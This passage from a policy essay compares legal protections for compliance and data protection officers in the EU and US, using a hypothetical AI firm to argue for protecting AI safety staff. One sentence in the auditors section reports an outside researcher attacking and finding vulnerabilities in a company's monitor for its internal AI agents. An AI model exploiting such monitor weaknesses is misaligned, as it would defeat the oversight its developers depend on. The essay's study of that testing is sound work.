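The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a compliance department that is independent of their operations. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the data protection officer, who monitors how an organization handles personal data. In the United States, the 2016 text of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 38a-1 gives investment funds' chief compliance officers a similar position.

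| | Platform's head of compliance (EU) | Data protection officer (EU) | Fund's chief compliance officer (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | GDPR, Article 38 | SEC Rule 38a-1 |
| Who can remove this person | The company, if its management body approves first | The employer | The fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors |
| Limits on the reasons | None in the article | Never for performing the officer's tasks | None in the rule |
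| Reports to | The management body | The highest level of management | The board, with a private meeting with independent directors at least once a year |
| Pay and resources | "Sufficient" resources | Resources necessary for the tasks | The board, including a majority of independent directors, approves pay |

Suppose Ines is Marlow's head of safety, and a vice-president wants to remove her because she has delayed two launches. Under a rule like Article 41, the vice-president would need approval from Marlow's management body. That helps Ines if the body's members are willing to disagree with the vice-president, but the body does not have to give a reason for removing her. Platforms must also give regulators the name of their head of compliance, so a regulator would know whom to ask about.

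Under a rule like the GDPR's, Marlow could not fire Ines for delaying launches, but it could fire her and claim another reason. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes such a dispute in a Brussels court. The employer could not prove that it had dismissed its data protection officer for reasons unrelated to the role, so the court awarded the officer three months' salary. An award of that size would not deter Marlow if a delayed launch cost it millions.

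Under Germany's much stricter law, an employer that must have a data protection officer can normally dismiss that officer only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the job without notice. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post, so the employer cannot avoid it by removing the officer from the post first. In the *Leistritz* case, a German company dismissed its data protection officer in a restructuring that outsourced her work. The German courts held that this was not a good enough reason, and in 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may have such strict rules. A similar law for safety staff would cover dismissals in restructurings, one of the most common ways they lose their jobs.

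The CJEU has also limited these protections. *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, which represents employees. The company argued that he could not do both jobs impartially. The court ruled that national law may require just cause for any dismissal, even one unrelated to the officer's work, but may not protect an officer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. Marlow would therefore not have to keep a head of safety who could not do the job.

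The American rule takes the decision away from management. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it explained that executives at fund managers had overruled their compliance staff for business reasons. Some had let favored investors continue harmful short-term trading after compliance staff pointed it out. Those staff may have had no access to the fund's directors or felt unable to approach them. Under the rule, the vice-president could not remove Ines, and she could complain about the vice-president at her private meeting with the independent directors.

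The directors can remove the compliance chief at any time, which gives her a reason to speak up and some protection. The SEC expected that an officer who hid a serious failure from the board would risk both her job and her career.

### Whether protected posts work

The best evidence comes from a survey of data protection officers and their employers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, collected 17,490 responses for its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The share reporting that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job ranged from zero to 4.35%, depending on the country.

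This encouraging result may be unreliable, because organizations completed 15,108 of the questionnaires and few employers will tell a regulator that they punished their own privacy officer. Some officers may also escape punishment because they avoid conflict or because everyone ignores them. The survey gives some reason to suspect this. In the median country, only about 46% of officers worked full time in the role. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to top management, although the law requires it. Many national regulators found that officers lacked resources, and one warned that officers without their own budget might hesitate to criticize an employer that could cut their funding.

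An employer can therefore weaken the officer's job without removing the officer. Staff in Google's AI responsibility unit feared something similar when the company moved them.

The evidence on American funds is weaker. The SEC's explanation of its rule describes the problem well but could only predict the rule's effects. Several years later, the Independent Directors Council's *Board Oversight of Fund Compliance* called the chief compliance officer one of the rule's most important additions. But the council speaks for fund directors, who gained power from the rule, and its opinion doesn't measure violations. A better test would compare violations at similar funds before and after they appointed a protected officer, but every fund had to comply by October 2004, which left no obvious comparison group.

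Protecting one person also does little for the rest of the team. Even if the head of Microsoft's ethics and society team had been protected, the company could still have moved or laid off everyone under that person. Both EU laws require resources, but the terms "sufficient" and "necessary" are open to wide interpretation. A staffing disclosure would at least have shown that Microsoft's team was shrinking.

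Disclosure rules and job protections would work better together. If Ines had to sign Marlow's staffing report, she would probably know that 50 of the "safety staff" were product engineers, and job protections would bar the vice-president from firing her for refusing to sign.

Yoo and colleagues note that NHS England requires both the makers of health software and the organizations that use it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration. Under a similar rule for the CV assistant, Marlow and each employer that used it would have to appoint a named reviewer. If Marlow left its post empty, the employers' reviewers would soon notice that nobody answered their questions. A registration requirement would also prevent Marlow from filling the post by changing an engineer's title, but AI safety has no equivalent registration.

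### Outside auditors as a substitute

Companies could instead rely on outside auditors, which the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire. Auditors are more independent than employees and can compare one company with another. Outsiders also find things employees miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

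But an auditor usually stays for only a few weeks. Suppose Marlow's auditor visits every January and Marlow closes its frontier safety team in March. If Marlow releases a model every six weeks, about seven will come out before the auditor returns. The auditor may find that nobody tested them properly, but by then people will have been using some of them for months.

In 2003, the SEC considered requiring outside compliance reviews of investment funds but decided against it for the time being, though it thought they could be a useful supplement. It also rejected the idea that a fund's compliance chief should work only for the fund, not for the firm that manages it. The SEC argued that such a person would depend on information filtered by senior managers, who would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. An auditor of an AI company would have the same problems. Most of the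 useful conversations in the CV assistant's development took place before there was anything to audit.

Auditors also need knowledgeable people inside the company. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms and makes each platform's compliance officers organize and supervise the company's part in them. If Marlow had lost those people, its auditor would see mainly what the product teams chose to show.

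Auditors would be well suited to checking the staffing figures, because this takes little technical knowledge. If Marlow's auditor picked ten names at random from the list of 150 safety staff and asked each person what they had worked on that month, the chance of missing all 50 relabelled engineers would be about 1.5%.
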